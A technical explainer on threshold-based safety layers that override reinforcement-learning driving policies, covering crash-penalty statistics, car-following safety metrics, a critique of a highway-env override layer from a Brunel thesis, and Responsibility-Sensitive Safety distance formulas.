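# Threshold-based safety layers that override reinforcement-learning driving policies: design choices and what they guarantee

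## What a safety layer does to a learned driving policy

A driving policy is a function that maps what a car observes (its own speed, the positions of other vehicles, the colour of a traffic light) to a driving action, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. Engineers can write this function by hand, fit it to recordings of human drivers, or have a computer find it by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. A policy learned by reinforcement can drive very well on average and still choose a bad action in a situation that was rare in training. Many designs therefore place a safety layer between the policy and the car. The layer measures how close the car is to danger and changes the car's action when a measurement crosses a threshold.

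The measurements are called safety key performance indicators, or safety KPIs, and the simplest is the gap to the car ahead. The ego vehicle is the car that the policy controls. An intervention is a control step on which the layer executes something other than the policy's proposed action, and the intervention rate is the share of control steps that are interventions. A false alarm is an intervention when the policy's action would have been safe. Because the layer needs only the proposed action and the observations, engineers can add it to any driving software, and researchers have tested several layers on software trained by imitation or programmed conventionally.

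### How rewards produce a policy

In each round of reinforcement learning, the learning program, or agent, observes the current state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and lands in a new state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a drive. The designer decides only what to reward or penalize, and nobody labels the right action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Car Path Planning and Control* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives typical choices: rewards for keeping a safe distance, arriving on time or saving fuel, and penalties for speeding or leaving the planned route.

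*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy, trained in simulation, that sets only the car's acceleration, choosing a value from −4 to +2 m/s² every 0.04 seconds. The policy observes the car's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, the spacing between them, the distance to the stop line and the state of the light. Most of the reward concerns ordinary driving, such as keeping a sensible gap, driving smoothly and obeying the light and the speed limit. Two penalties concern safety. One grows from 0 to −1 as the predicted time to a collision falls from 4 seconds to zero. The other subtracts 50 points for a collision, which also ends the episode. All terms except the collision penalty lie between −1 and +1 before weighting.

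Training maximises the average reward over many episodes, so a 50-point crash penalty has little effect when crashes are rare. If a policy crashes in one episode out of a million, the crashes lower its average by 0.00005 points per episode. (The paper also lists a weight of 50 for the collision term. Multiplying the penalty by this weight would make the reduction 0.0025 points, which is still tiny.) A slightly smoother ride can raise the average by more than that. Even an excellent average doesn't guarantee that any single action is safe, because the average is the same whether the one crash in a million was unavoidable or the car accelerated into a stationary lorry in clear weather.

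Kumar and colleagues concede that their trained agent may still act unsafely, so they add a small safety layer that can override it. When the gap between the two cars is shorter than a safe distance computed from their speeds, the agent's car brakes at 4 m/s² whatever the policy proposes.

### Why a rare crash spoils the learning signal

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) works out the effect of the obvious response, a larger penalty, and its analysis remains the clearest argument for keeping hard safety constraints outside the learned policy.

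Suppose each crash-free attempt at a manoeuvre such as overtaking earns a reward R between −1 and 1, and each crash earns −r. If a crash happens with probability p, crashes contribute −p·r to the average reward. When p·r is small, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a careful one. To rule this out, p·r must be large compared with 1, so r must be much larger than 1/p. For the paper's target of p = 10⁻⁹, r must be well over a billion.

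Their training method estimates from a sample of drives which change to the policy would raise the average reward, and the estimate is only as good as the sample is quiet. The paper bounds the noise from below:

Var[R] ≥ p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)², which is roughly p·r² when r is large.

With r = 10¹⁰, crashes shift the average reward by −10, which is the intended deterrent. But the variance is about 10¹¹, so the reward for a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 316,000, whereas the rewards that distinguish a good overtake from a clumsy one lie between −1 and 1. Averaging n attempts divides the standard deviation by √n, so reducing the error in the average to 1 takes about 10¹¹ attempts.

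Almost every batch of training data would contain no crashes and so no information about them. When a crash did occur, it would outweigh the rest of the data. If p is the probability of a crash per attempt, the first crash takes 1/p attempts on average. The merging manoeuvre in the paper lasts about 250 decisions at ten per second, or 25 seconds, so a billion attempts would take roughly 800 years of driving. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, the standard way to reduce noise, does not solve the problem because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate.

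One reasonable objection to the 1/p figure is that it assumes crashes are as rare in training as on the road, whereas developers can deliberately create dangerous situations in a simulator. Kumar and colleagues added 200 synthetic lead-car trajectories to 95 recorded ones, partly because real recordings lack moments that call for maximum braking. *AuthSim* (2025) describes an efficient method for generating safety-critical test scenarios. Generating such situations makes near-crashes common enough to learn from, but the crash rate in training then no longer equals the rate on the road, and situations that nobody thought to generate stay as rare as before.

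The other objection is that a designer can build safety into training as a constraint instead of a giant penalty. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) computes one update direction for efficient driving and another for the safety constraints, then combines them so that they conflict as little as possible. In simulated multi-lane traffic, the resulting policy reached "near-zero" constraint violations, which is a good result but only a measured frequency. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes such methods as soft constraints. They have the advantage of needing no model of the car or the traffic, but they can be unsafe during training and come with no formal guarantee afterwards. The 2016 argument therefore shows that sampling rewards is an impractical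 way to establish a crash probability of one in a billion, but not that reinforcement learning cannot produce a safe driver.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues responded by splitting the policy in two, a division that has lasted. The learned part outputs "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and for each other car whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear. A planner that involves no learning then searches for the best trajectory over the next second, under hard constraints. The car may not leave the roadway, and it may not come close to a spot where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. They write that this always ensures functional safety, which is too strong a claim because the prediction in the second constraint can be wrong. They tried the scheme on a double merge, where traffic from two sides has to cross over, but they used proprietary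 software and call the result a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

### One control step

A safety layer applies that division to a policy that outputs ordinary driving actions. At each control step, the sensors deliver the state and the policy proposes an action, such as an acceleration of +1 m/s². The layer computes its KPIs from the state and compares each with its threshold. If all are on the safe side, the proposal goes to the motor and brakes unchanged; otherwise, the layer executes a different action. A new step begins every 0.04 seconds in the system of Kumar and colleagues and every 0.1 seconds in that of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car moves 1.2 or 3 metres between steps, respectively.

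Safety layers differ in whether they check the situation or the action. Kumar and colleagues describe their override as a projection of where the agent's action will lead, but the rule they print compares only the current gap with the safe distance. The printed rule is simpler to run, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that is already braking firmly from one that is accelerating, and overrides both.

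Krasowski and colleagues define the stricter kind of check. A safety function takes a state and an action and returns 1 only if every state that could follow is safe and leaves at least one further action that passes the same check. If the car starts in a verified state, an acceptable action therefore exists at every step of the drive. To meet this requirement, a threshold must trip while the fallback (the action or controller that the layer uses instead of the policy) can still avert the danger, and waiting until the danger is visible may be too late. The check may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one, so false alarms are part of the design.

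A safety layer can intervene in three ways. Action replacement discards an unsafe action and executes a fallback. Action projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest one that satisfies the safety condition. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Authors use these labels loosely. Kumar and colleagues, for example, call their override action masking, but it is action replacement because the brakes take over after the policy has chosen.

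### Four measurements and their blind spots

Most threshold layers for car following use four quantities. Let v be the speed of the ego vehicle, u the speed of the car ahead, x and y the positions of their front bumpers, and L the length of the car ahead.

- Gap: d = y − x − L
- Time headway: d / v
- Time to collision: d / (v − u) if v is greater than u, otherwise infinite
- Required deceleration: (v − u)² / (2d) if v is greater than u, otherwise 0

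Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to cover the current gap, though definitions vary slightly. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) measures from front bumper to front bumper, which adds 0.15 seconds at 30 m/s for a car 4.5 metres long. Time to collision goes back to Hayward in 1972, according to a National Academies report. It assumes that both vehicles keep their current course and speed.

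The last formula comes from measuring motion relative to the car ahead. The ego vehicle approaches that car at v − u, and constant braking at a rate a cancels this speed over a distance of (v − u)²/(2a). Setting this distance equal to the gap gives the required deceleration. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) and *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) omit the 2 from the formula, which doubles every value. Readers therefore need to know which version produced a published threshold before they reuse it.

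The table works through three moments.

| | Closing on a slower car | A car has just cut in at equal speed | One second after that car starts braking at 6 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ego speed | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of car ahead | 20 m/s | 30 m/s | 24 m/s |
| Gap | 40 m | 10 m | 7 m |
| Time headway | 1.33 s | 0.33 s | 0.23 s |
| Time to collision | 4 s | infinite | 1.2 s |
| Required deceleration | 1.25 m/s² | 0 | 2.6 m/s² |

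Gentle braking is enough for the closing car to avoid a collision, so whether a safety layer would intervene depends on its threshold. Kumar and colleagues penalise times to collision below 4 seconds, which is this car's current value, and cite a range of 1.5 to 5 seconds from earlier work. The 2026 study of electric vehicles counts critical events using cut-offs of 1 to 4 seconds for time to collision and 2 to 5 m/s² for required deceleration. A layer with a 1.5-second cut-off would not intervene until the gap had shrunk to 15 metres, when the car would need to brake at 3.3 m/s².

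The braking needed at a given time to collision also rises with closing speed. Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. At 1.5 seconds, the car needs 3.3 m/s² if the closing speed is 10 m/s and 6.7 m/s² if it is 20 m/s, which may be more than the fallback can deliver. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, includes the brake threat number, which accounts for this by dividing the required deceleration by the deceleration available. When the result is 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

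The cut-in is harder to detect. At equal speeds the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, so a layer that checks only those two measures classifies a car ten metres behind another at motorway speed as safe. Only headway shows the risk. In *Comparative Analysis of Safety Performance Indicators Based on Inductive Loop Detector Data*, Mamdoohi, Zavareh and colleagues found a considerable number of events on real roads that were risky by headway but safe by time to collision.

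After the car ahead has braked hard for one second, the calculated braking requirement of 2.6 m/s² is still too optimistic because it assumes that the car ahead then holds its speed. If that car keeps braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle has to match that deceleration and also shed the closing speed, which requires 8.6 m/s² in total. Thresholds based on the worst braking the car ahead might do avoid this error but require longer gaps.

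Headway is a weak measure of safety at low speed. A car moving at 0.5 m/s two metres behind another has a headway of 4 seconds, which seems comfortable, and the value grows without limit as the car stops. Kumar and colleagues therefore rewarded distance instead of headway. A fixed threshold also treats each instant in isolation. In *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds*, nine people in a driving simulator followed a car that braked, and they sometimes braked when no threshold explained it. Because the study had only nine participants and measured how safe they felt, it is better evidence about comfort than about crashes.

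### Proofs, probabilities and crash counts

Claims that a layer is safe come in three kinds, and papers do not always make clear which one they offer.

A conditional guarantee is a proof that a property holds if stated assumptions about the car, its sensors and other road users are true. Krasowski and colleagues stress that the proof needs a model that covers everything the real system can do that affects safety, and is impossible without one. They add that designers often prove only a weaker property, "legal safety", which does not count an unavoidable collision caused by another road user as a violation.

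In the cut-in, a safety layer can follow its rule at every control step and the car can still crash. Suppose the rule is to brake at 4 m/s² whenever headway is under one second, and the layer starts braking at the instant the car ahead begins to brake at 6 m/s². A 10-metre gap closes in 3.2 seconds, and the cars collide at a closing speed of about 6 m/s. A proof that the layer always follows its rule would be correct, but it would not guarantee that the car avoids a collision.

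A probability bound is an upper limit on the chance of a collision or other violation. Designers use one when they cannot put hard limits on sensor errors or other drivers' behavior and instead describe these with probability distributions. The bound is only as accurate as those distributions. Testers can measure a crash rate without a model by running the system many times and counting crashes, but the result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

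Crash counts are easy to over-read, above all when the count is zero. Suppose the true probability of a crash is p and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p, which gives about 3/n. So after 100 clean runs the crash probability could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence, and after 1,000 runs 0.3%. To support the figure of one in a billion from the 2016 argument, a tester would need three billion clean runs. Medicine has the same problem with new operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, and takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley with the apt title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

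The 3 comes from a one-sided 95% limit. A two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, as in a University of York note, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) warn against treating 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of future events. If the true crash rate were 3/n, another n runs would produce more than three crashes about a third of the time.

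Driving tests usually have too few independent trials. Control steps within one drive are not separate trials, so a million steps of 0.04 seconds, in drives of 100 seconds each, count as at most 400. Kumar and colleagues held back 63 recorded lead-car trajectories for testing. Even with no failures on any of them, the upper bound on the failure rate would be nearly 5% per trajectory. That bound is optimistic, because the trajectories all come from the same junction in Athens on the same morning.

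Small crash counts above zero can also mislead. Suppose a policy crashes 10 times in 1,000 runs without a layer and 5 times in another 1,000 with it. The observed crash rate has halved, but the difference of 5 crashes has a standard error of nearly 4, so it could be due to chance even if the layer had no effect.

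## Fixed distance thresholds: the Brunel highway override layer

The simplest kind of threshold is a fixed number of metres. Mirzarazi (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Driving through Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Brunel University London, designed a safety layer that uses such thresholds and tested it on learned policies in a highway simulator. The thesis contains no proof that the layer prevents crashes, so readers have to judge it by crash counts and by whether its rules make sense. They can check both because the thesis includes much of the code and the log of one crash.

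### Five indicators and two thresholds

The design monitors five safety KPIs:

- the distance to the vehicle ahead
- the distance to stationary obstacles, such as barriers and parked cars
- the sideways room left within the lane
- a reaction-time buffer for responding to a threat
- the likely severity of a crash, given the vehicles' relative speeds, masses and angle of collision

Each KPI has two thresholds. Above the higher one, Threshold1, the layer does nothing. Between the two, it applies at least one of three milder measures: it chooses between the actions of two separately trained agents, lowers the reward, or changes how training updates the policy. Mirzarazi calls all of this the "RL context", because learned agents still make the decisions. When any KPI falls below Threshold2, the "safety context" begins, and fixed rules replace unsafe actions.

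Only one of the milder measures, the choice between two agents, changes what the car does at that moment. The other two affect only what the policy learns, so they don't help a car whose policy has stopped learning.

A separate fail-safe covers hardware faults, lost communication, impaired sensors and conditions that the system was not designed for. It moves the car to a predefined safe state within a set time and should bring in the human driver. The override rules cannot handle these cases because they depend on correct measurements. If a faulty radar reads 80 metres when the gap is 8, every distance rule stays inactive. Mirzarazi did not test the fail-safe.

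The thesis is inconsistent about the direction of its threshold comparisons. In the text, a KPI above Threshold1 means no intervention, but in the diagram it triggers the override. The pseudocode for choosing between two agents follows the diagram, while the code for the safety context follows the text. Only the text's version makes sense for distances. A high crash severity is bad, so a layer that used all five KPIs would need to reverse the comparison for that one.

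### Two indicators in a highway simulator

Mirzarazi ran the experiments in highway-env, an open-source simulator of multi-lane traffic. By default, the policy makes one decision per second for up to 40 seconds, according to the *Highway* page of the Farama Foundation's documentation for the simulator. It chooses among five actions: "lane left", "lane right", "faster", "slower" and "idle", which keeps the target lane and speed unchanged. The reward has three parts: up to 0.4 for speed, up to 0.1 for keeping right, and −1 for a collision.

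This section covers three of the trained agents. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and PPO limits the size of each adjustment. DQN drove fast and overtook often, while PPO drove a little slower and kept its distance from other vehicles. A2C rarely slowed down or changed lanes, and it crashed in 95 of 100 episodes.

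The layer for highway-env uses two KPIs. The longitudinal KPI is the distance along the road to the nearest car in the same lane. A car counts as being in the same lane if it is less than 3 metres to the side. The lateral KPI is the sideways distance to the nearest car in another lane. The code uses that distance unchanged if the other car is within 5 metres along the road, doubles it if the car is between 5 and 10 metres along the road, and ignores the car beyond 10 metres.

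Neither KPI includes speed, although the policy observes the speeds of nearby cars. The layer therefore treats a car 9 metres ahead that is pulling away the same as one that the ego vehicle is approaching at 10 m/s. It ignores a fast car approaching from 12 metres behind in the next lane, so it could steer into that car's path. The code also ignores the sign of the longitudinal distance, so a car close behind activates the safety context just as one close ahead does, and slowing down for a car behind may increase the danger.

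### The replacement rules

At each step, the layer checks whether the safety context is active and, if so, whether the agent's action is unsafe. If both are true, it replaces the action with one from a fixed table.

| Unsafe action | Replacement |
| --- | --- |
| Faster | Idle if the nearest car in the lane is at least the longitudinal threshold away, otherwise slower |
| Lane left | Idle under the same condition, otherwise lane right if that side is clear, otherwise slower |
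| Lane right | Idle under the same condition, otherwise lane left if that side is clear, otherwise slower |
| Idle | Lane left or lane right if that side is clear, otherwise slower |
| Slower | Lane left or lane right if that side is clear, otherwise slower |

Slowing down is always the last choice, which is odd for a safety device. A car idling too close to the one ahead first tries to change lanes, and slows down only if neither side is clear. A side is clear if the nearby car is on the opposite side or beyond the lateral threshold, and the lateral KPI used for this check ignores speed. Mirzarazi presents the table as a demonstration and writes that real driving would need a more sophisticated strategy.

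In the crash test, the safety context was active when the longitudinal distance was below 10 metres or the lateral distance was below 6 metres. An earlier illustration in the thesis uses 4 metres for both thresholds. Mirzarazi does not derive any of these numbers from the car's speed or braking ability and recommends tuning them.

### Crash counts

The table gives the results for each setup, with exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

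| Setup | Crashes / episodes | Crash rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C alone | 95 / 100 | 95% | 89–98% |
| DQN alone | 24 / 100 | 24% | 16–34% |
| DQN with override layer | 2 / 30 | 6.7% | 0.8–22% |
| PPO alone | 2 / 100 | 2% | 0.2–7.0% |
| DQN and PPO with arbitration | 1 / 100 | 1% | 0.03–5.4% |

Fisher's exact test, which directly compares the counts for DQN with and without the override layer, gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the layer had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in roughly one comparison in 25. The two intervals overlap, but checking for overlap is a cruder comparison. The data are consistent with a reduction of about 1 to 28 percentage points, so the layer probably helped, but 30 episodes are too few to show by how much.

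The comparison also uses separate sets of episodes. Running the same trained agent through the same traffic twice, once with the layer on and once with it off, would have removed chance differences in traffic and given a much more precise estimate of the layer's effect. In absolute terms, two crashes in less than 20 minutes of simulated driving is a poor record.

The layer blocked 230 actions in fewer than 1,200 control steps, or about one in five. At DQN's usual crash rate, 30 episodes would produce about seven crashes, so the layer averted perhaps five, or one for every 46 interventions. Many of the interventions were probably false alarms, though the ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem because one dangerous approach can trigger several in a row. At one point the agent kept choosing "faster" for nine seconds, and the layer changed it to "idle" each time.

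### Arbitration between two agents

Mirzarazi also tested one of the milder measures. DQN and PPO both observe the traffic and propose an action, and a second rule table resolves any disagreement. "Slower" takes priority over every other action, and "idle" takes priority over "faster". If one agent proposes changing lanes and the other proposes carrying on, the car stays in its lane when the car ahead is far enough away, and otherwise changes lanes if the side is clear. If one proposes "lane left" and the other "lane right", the car moves away from the nearest car. If no rule applies, the car takes DQN's action.

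In 100 episodes, the car crashed once with arbitration, twice with PPO alone and 24 times with DQN alone. Mirzarazi calls the improvement over DQN substantial, and it is far too large to be chance. But using PPO without DQN or a safety layer would have achieved nearly the same result. Distinguishing a 1% crash rate from a 2% one with 80% power would take about 2,300 episodes of each.

The override counts are consistent with this. The arbitration rules overrode 3,244 of DQN's actions, out of at most 4,000, and 472 of PPO's. So the car followed PPO's action instead of DQN's at least 81% of the time. The experiment mainly shows that a cautious agent can restrain a reckless one if the rules favour caution. It remains unknown whether adding a second agent improves a policy that is already careful.

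Mirzarazi acknowledges that when both agents propose unsafe actions, the arbitration rules can only choose between them. This may happen more often than one would expect of "redundant" agents. Although the two use different algorithms, they learned from the same reward in the same simulator, so a situation that was rare in training was rare for both.

The two-threshold design applies arbitration only at distances between the two thresholds, but the tested code applies it whenever the agents disagree, at any distance. The override and the arbitration also ran in separate experiments, so the thesis has no results for the complete design.

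### A penalty with no effect on training

Another milder measure adds a safety penalty to PPO's training. When the distance d to the car ahead is less than 10 metres, the penalty is s = 0.1 × (10 − d), and otherwise it is zero. After retraining with the penalty, PPO kept an average distance of 59.2 metres over 30 episodes, compared with 51.9 metres for the original agent. Mirzarazi calls the penalty's contribution remarkable but notes that the two agents did not drive under identical conditions.

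The printed code cannot have produced this effect. PPO training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)

where A measures how much better an action turned out than expected, ρ is the new policy's probability of choosing that action divided by the old policy's, and "clip" keeps ρ close to 1. Mirzarazi's code subtracts s from both terms:

min(ρA − s, clip(ρ)A − s) = min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − s

The penalty depends only on recorded distances, which stay the same however the update changes the policy. It therefore lowers every candidate policy's score by the same amount. Its derivative with respect to the policy's parameters is zero, so training proceeds exactly as it would without the penalty. The extra 7 metres must come from something else, most likely chance differences in training and traffic. The thesis's design chapter gives a different formula, which would have worked as a penalty because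 it places s inside A, where ρ multiplies it.

### The logged crash

The first crash with the override layer active came at step 424, in the eleventh episode. In the log, the ego vehicle is in the leftmost lane, travelling at 20.33 m/s. One car is almost directly in front, 3.87 metres ahead and 0.34 metres to the left. Another is 3.00 metres ahead and 2.16 metres to the right. DQN proposed "lane left", the layer classified the action as safe, and the cars collided.

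Mirzarazi explains that DQN was moving away from the car on its right, but there was no lane to the left. The simulator treats an unavailable action as "idle", according to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page, so the ego vehicle carried on towards the car in front.

On this account, the threshold correctly activated the safety context, because the distance was far below 10 metres. The mistake came in the next check, on whether the action was unsafe. The layer checked "lane left", and there was no car to the left. If it had first worked out what the simulator would execute, it would have checked "idle", which the rule table can replace with a lane change or "slower". The fix looks easy, because the ego vehicle's lane number is already an input to the check. More generally, a safety layer has to check the action the vehicle will execute, after every later component has changed it.

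The lateral KPI gave no warning either. The car on the right was less than 3 metres to the side, so the printed code counts it as in the ego vehicle's lane and leaves it out of the lateral measurement.

The log's coordinates may instead describe the scene after the last action, since the entry already marks the ego vehicle as crashed. The ego vehicle was slightly to the right of the car it hit, as it would be near the end of a lane change from the right. In that case, "lane left" was a real lane change, and the layer let the ego vehicle move into an occupied lane. The positions one second earlier would show which reading is correct, but the thesis does not include them.

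In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, every car is 5 metres long, and the observed distance is the difference between the two vehicles' positions, with no allowance for their length. Two cars in line therefore touch when the recorded distance is 5 metres. At 3.87 metres they overlap by more than a metre, which fits the crash marker. By the same measure, they also overlap at the 4-metre distance that Mirzarazi marks as "critical" in the plots.

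However, the thesis also shows one car approaching another at 3.78 metres with no crash reported. In the crash log, the sideways positions of the other four cars are exactly 2.5 metres apart, although lanes in highway-env are 4 metres wide by default. Mirzarazi may have used the wrong factor to convert the simulator's normalised coordinates into metres, so all the distances in the thesis are best treated as approximate.

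### How far "slower" can slow the car

When the rules leave no other action available, the layer selects "slower". In highway-env, this action lowers the car's target speed rather than applying the brakes directly. A simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. The default targets are 20, 25 and 30 m/s, according to the Farama Foundation's *Control* page.

The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* shows that the program handles a "slower" request by finding the target speed closest to the car's current speed and choosing the next lower one, if there is one. A car at 30 m/s gets a target of 25, a car at 25 gets 20, and a car at 20 stays at 20 however often the layer requests "slower". Mirzarazi used the default settings, so unless it crashed, the ego vehicle could never drive slower than 20 m/s (72 km/h).

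In the logged crash, the ego vehicle was travelling at 20.33 m/s. Even if the layer had recognised the danger and chosen "slower", the car would have slowed by only a third of a metre per second. Only a lane change could have helped, but there was a car on the right and no lane on the left.

This minimum causes no trouble in flowing traffic. Code published by the Farama Foundation sets the simulator's speed limit at 30 m/s and starts the other cars at 70% to 80% of it, or 21 to 24 m/s, so an ego vehicle that slows to 20 m/s will gradually drop back from them. But the other cars have no such minimum, and the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* lets them brake at up to 6 m/s² for traffic ahead. If one slows to 15 m/s, the ego vehicle at its minimum speed still closes on it at 5 m/s.

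Because the fallback cannot stop the ego vehicle, the layer does not meet the requirement of Krasowski and colleagues that every verified state leave at least one safe action. A better threshold would not fix this, since no distance is long enough if the car ahead stops and the neighbouring lanes are full. The crash counts are also limited evidence about real cars, which can brake at all speeds, because some of the crashes may result from the simulator's action list.

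### What a 10-metre threshold can handle

Suppose the fallback could brake at 5 m/s², the limit highway-env sets when a policy controls acceleration directly. If the car ahead holds its speed, the formula for required deceleration gives √(2 × 5 × 10) = 10 m/s as the maximum closing speed the fallback could handle with a 10-metre gap. If the obstacle is stationary, the closing speed is the car's own speed, so the car would need 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s.

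That calculation assumes 10 metres of empty road and an immediate response. If the simulator's definition of distance is taken literally, a recorded distance of 10 metres leaves only 5 metres between the bumpers. Because the layer checks once a second, the cars may also cross the threshold just after a check, which delays braking by nearly a second. The table gives the highest closing speed at which braking at 5 m/s² can prevent a collision in each case.

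| Free road at the threshold | Braking starts at once | Braking starts 1 second later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 6.2 m/s |
| 5 m | 7.1 m/s | 3.7 m/s |

When the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the cars ahead at 21 to 24 m/s, the gap closes at 6 to 9 m/s. The 10-metre threshold can therefore prevent collisions with ordinary traffic in the simulator only under the most favourable assumptions.

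The simulator's own speed controller produces much the same result. It brakes harder at first (8.3 m/s² when the target is 5 m/s below the current speed) and then eases off. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s behind a car doing a steady 22 m/s, and the layer requests "slower" as soon as the distance reaches 10 metres and again a second later. The cars come about 6.5 metres closer before their speeds match. That leaves 3.5 metres if there were 10 metres of free road between them, but if there were only 5, they collide after 0.9 seconds at a closing speed of about 4 m/s.

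The simulator's other cars follow a more cautious rule, in which the desired distance grows with speed. When both cars travel at the same speed v, the desired distance is 10 metres plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds, or 10 + 1.5v. At 25 m/s this is 47.5 metres. Mirzarazi's layer activates at 10 metres, which is these cars' desired distance at a standstill. Raising the fixed threshold to 47.5 metres would trigger constant false alarms in slow traffic, so later designs compute the safe distance from the speeds of both cars, and a more recent layer for highway-env varies its threshold.

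## Thresholds from worst-case braking: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the Israeli driving-systems maker Mobileye, proposed the best-known formula for a safe distance that depends on both cars' speeds. The formula, part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, assumes the car ahead brakes as hard as it reasonably might and requires enough room to stop behind it.

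Responsibility-Sensitive Safety was designed as a formula because confirming by test driving that a car met the target of one fatal accident per billion hours, a thousandth of the human rate, would take about 30 billion miles. If engineers then changed one line of the planning code, they would have to start again.

The simulated driving system in *Patronus* (Pal, 2026), which was not trained by reinforcement learning in traffic, still uses fixed thresholds. It brakes fully when clearance falls below 0.5 metres or time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. Pal plans to replace both with thresholds that depend on speed.

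### The distance, term by term

Suppose the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The ego vehicle needs a response time t before its own brakes act, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. Let v be the speed of the ego vehicle and u the speed of the car ahead. Let a be the ego vehicle's highest acceleration during the response time, b the braking it guarantees afterwards, and B the hardest braking of the car ahead. The minimum safe gap is

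d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative.

In this example, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s².

- In the response time the ego vehicle covers 10 metres at its current speed.
- Accelerating adds 0.4 metres and raises its speed to 21.5 m/s.
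- Braking from 21.5 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 57.8 metres.
- The car ahead covers 25 metres before it stops, which the formula subtracts.

The result is about 43 metres, or a headway of 2.2 seconds. The highway-env layer's fixed 10-metre threshold is less than a quarter of this. Most of the distance comes from the deliberate assumption that the ego vehicle brakes weakly while the car ahead brakes hard. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

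| Assumption changed | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43 m |
| Guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m |
| Hardest braking ahead of 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48 m |
| Response time of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 63 m |
| Car ahead can stop instantly | 68 m |

The formula compares only the two stopping points, which is enough if the car ahead can brake harder than the ego vehicle. Once their speeds are equal, the car ahead becomes the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

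Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the shortcut fails when the ego vehicle has the better brakes. If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at 4, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the ego vehicle stops well short of where the other car stops. But the ego vehicle closes 2.4 metres on that car before their speeds match, so with a smaller gap they collide while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case. The original proof is still correct, since it assumes that the car ahead brakes harder. But that assumption is easy to violate, because the 2017 paper suggests a higher guaranteed rate for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver.

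### The proper response and why it works

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The ego vehicle must then make the "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops, it may not set off while the gap is too short.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over time. The car starts from rest in a situation that is not dangerous. Before it could hit the car ahead, the gap would have to shrink to the safe distance. That distance is defined to leave just enough room for the proper response to work, whatever the car ahead does within its limit. The response ends with the gap safe again or with the car stationary and waiting for a safe gap. Either way, the car is back where the argument started, so the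 same reasoning covers every later dangerous moment.

This meets Krasowski and colleagues' requirement that every verified state have at least one safe action, which here is always braking at b. The "slower" command in highway-env did not meet that requirement. A layer that checks the gap only at intervals must include the wait for the next check in the response time, along with the delays in the sensors, computer and brakes.

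The rule also handles several cars at once without much computation. Each neighbouring car sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. This works only because RSS never requires a car to speed up. If it required acceleration whenever someone approached fast from behind, that requirement could conflict with the need to brake for the car ahead.

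Other researchers have checked the argument by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the car-following part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining continuous motion with discrete decisions. It proves that no collision occurs in the model, then derives Python code from the model in steps that keep the proof valid. This rules out errors in the algebra or code, but not a wrong assumption about brakes.

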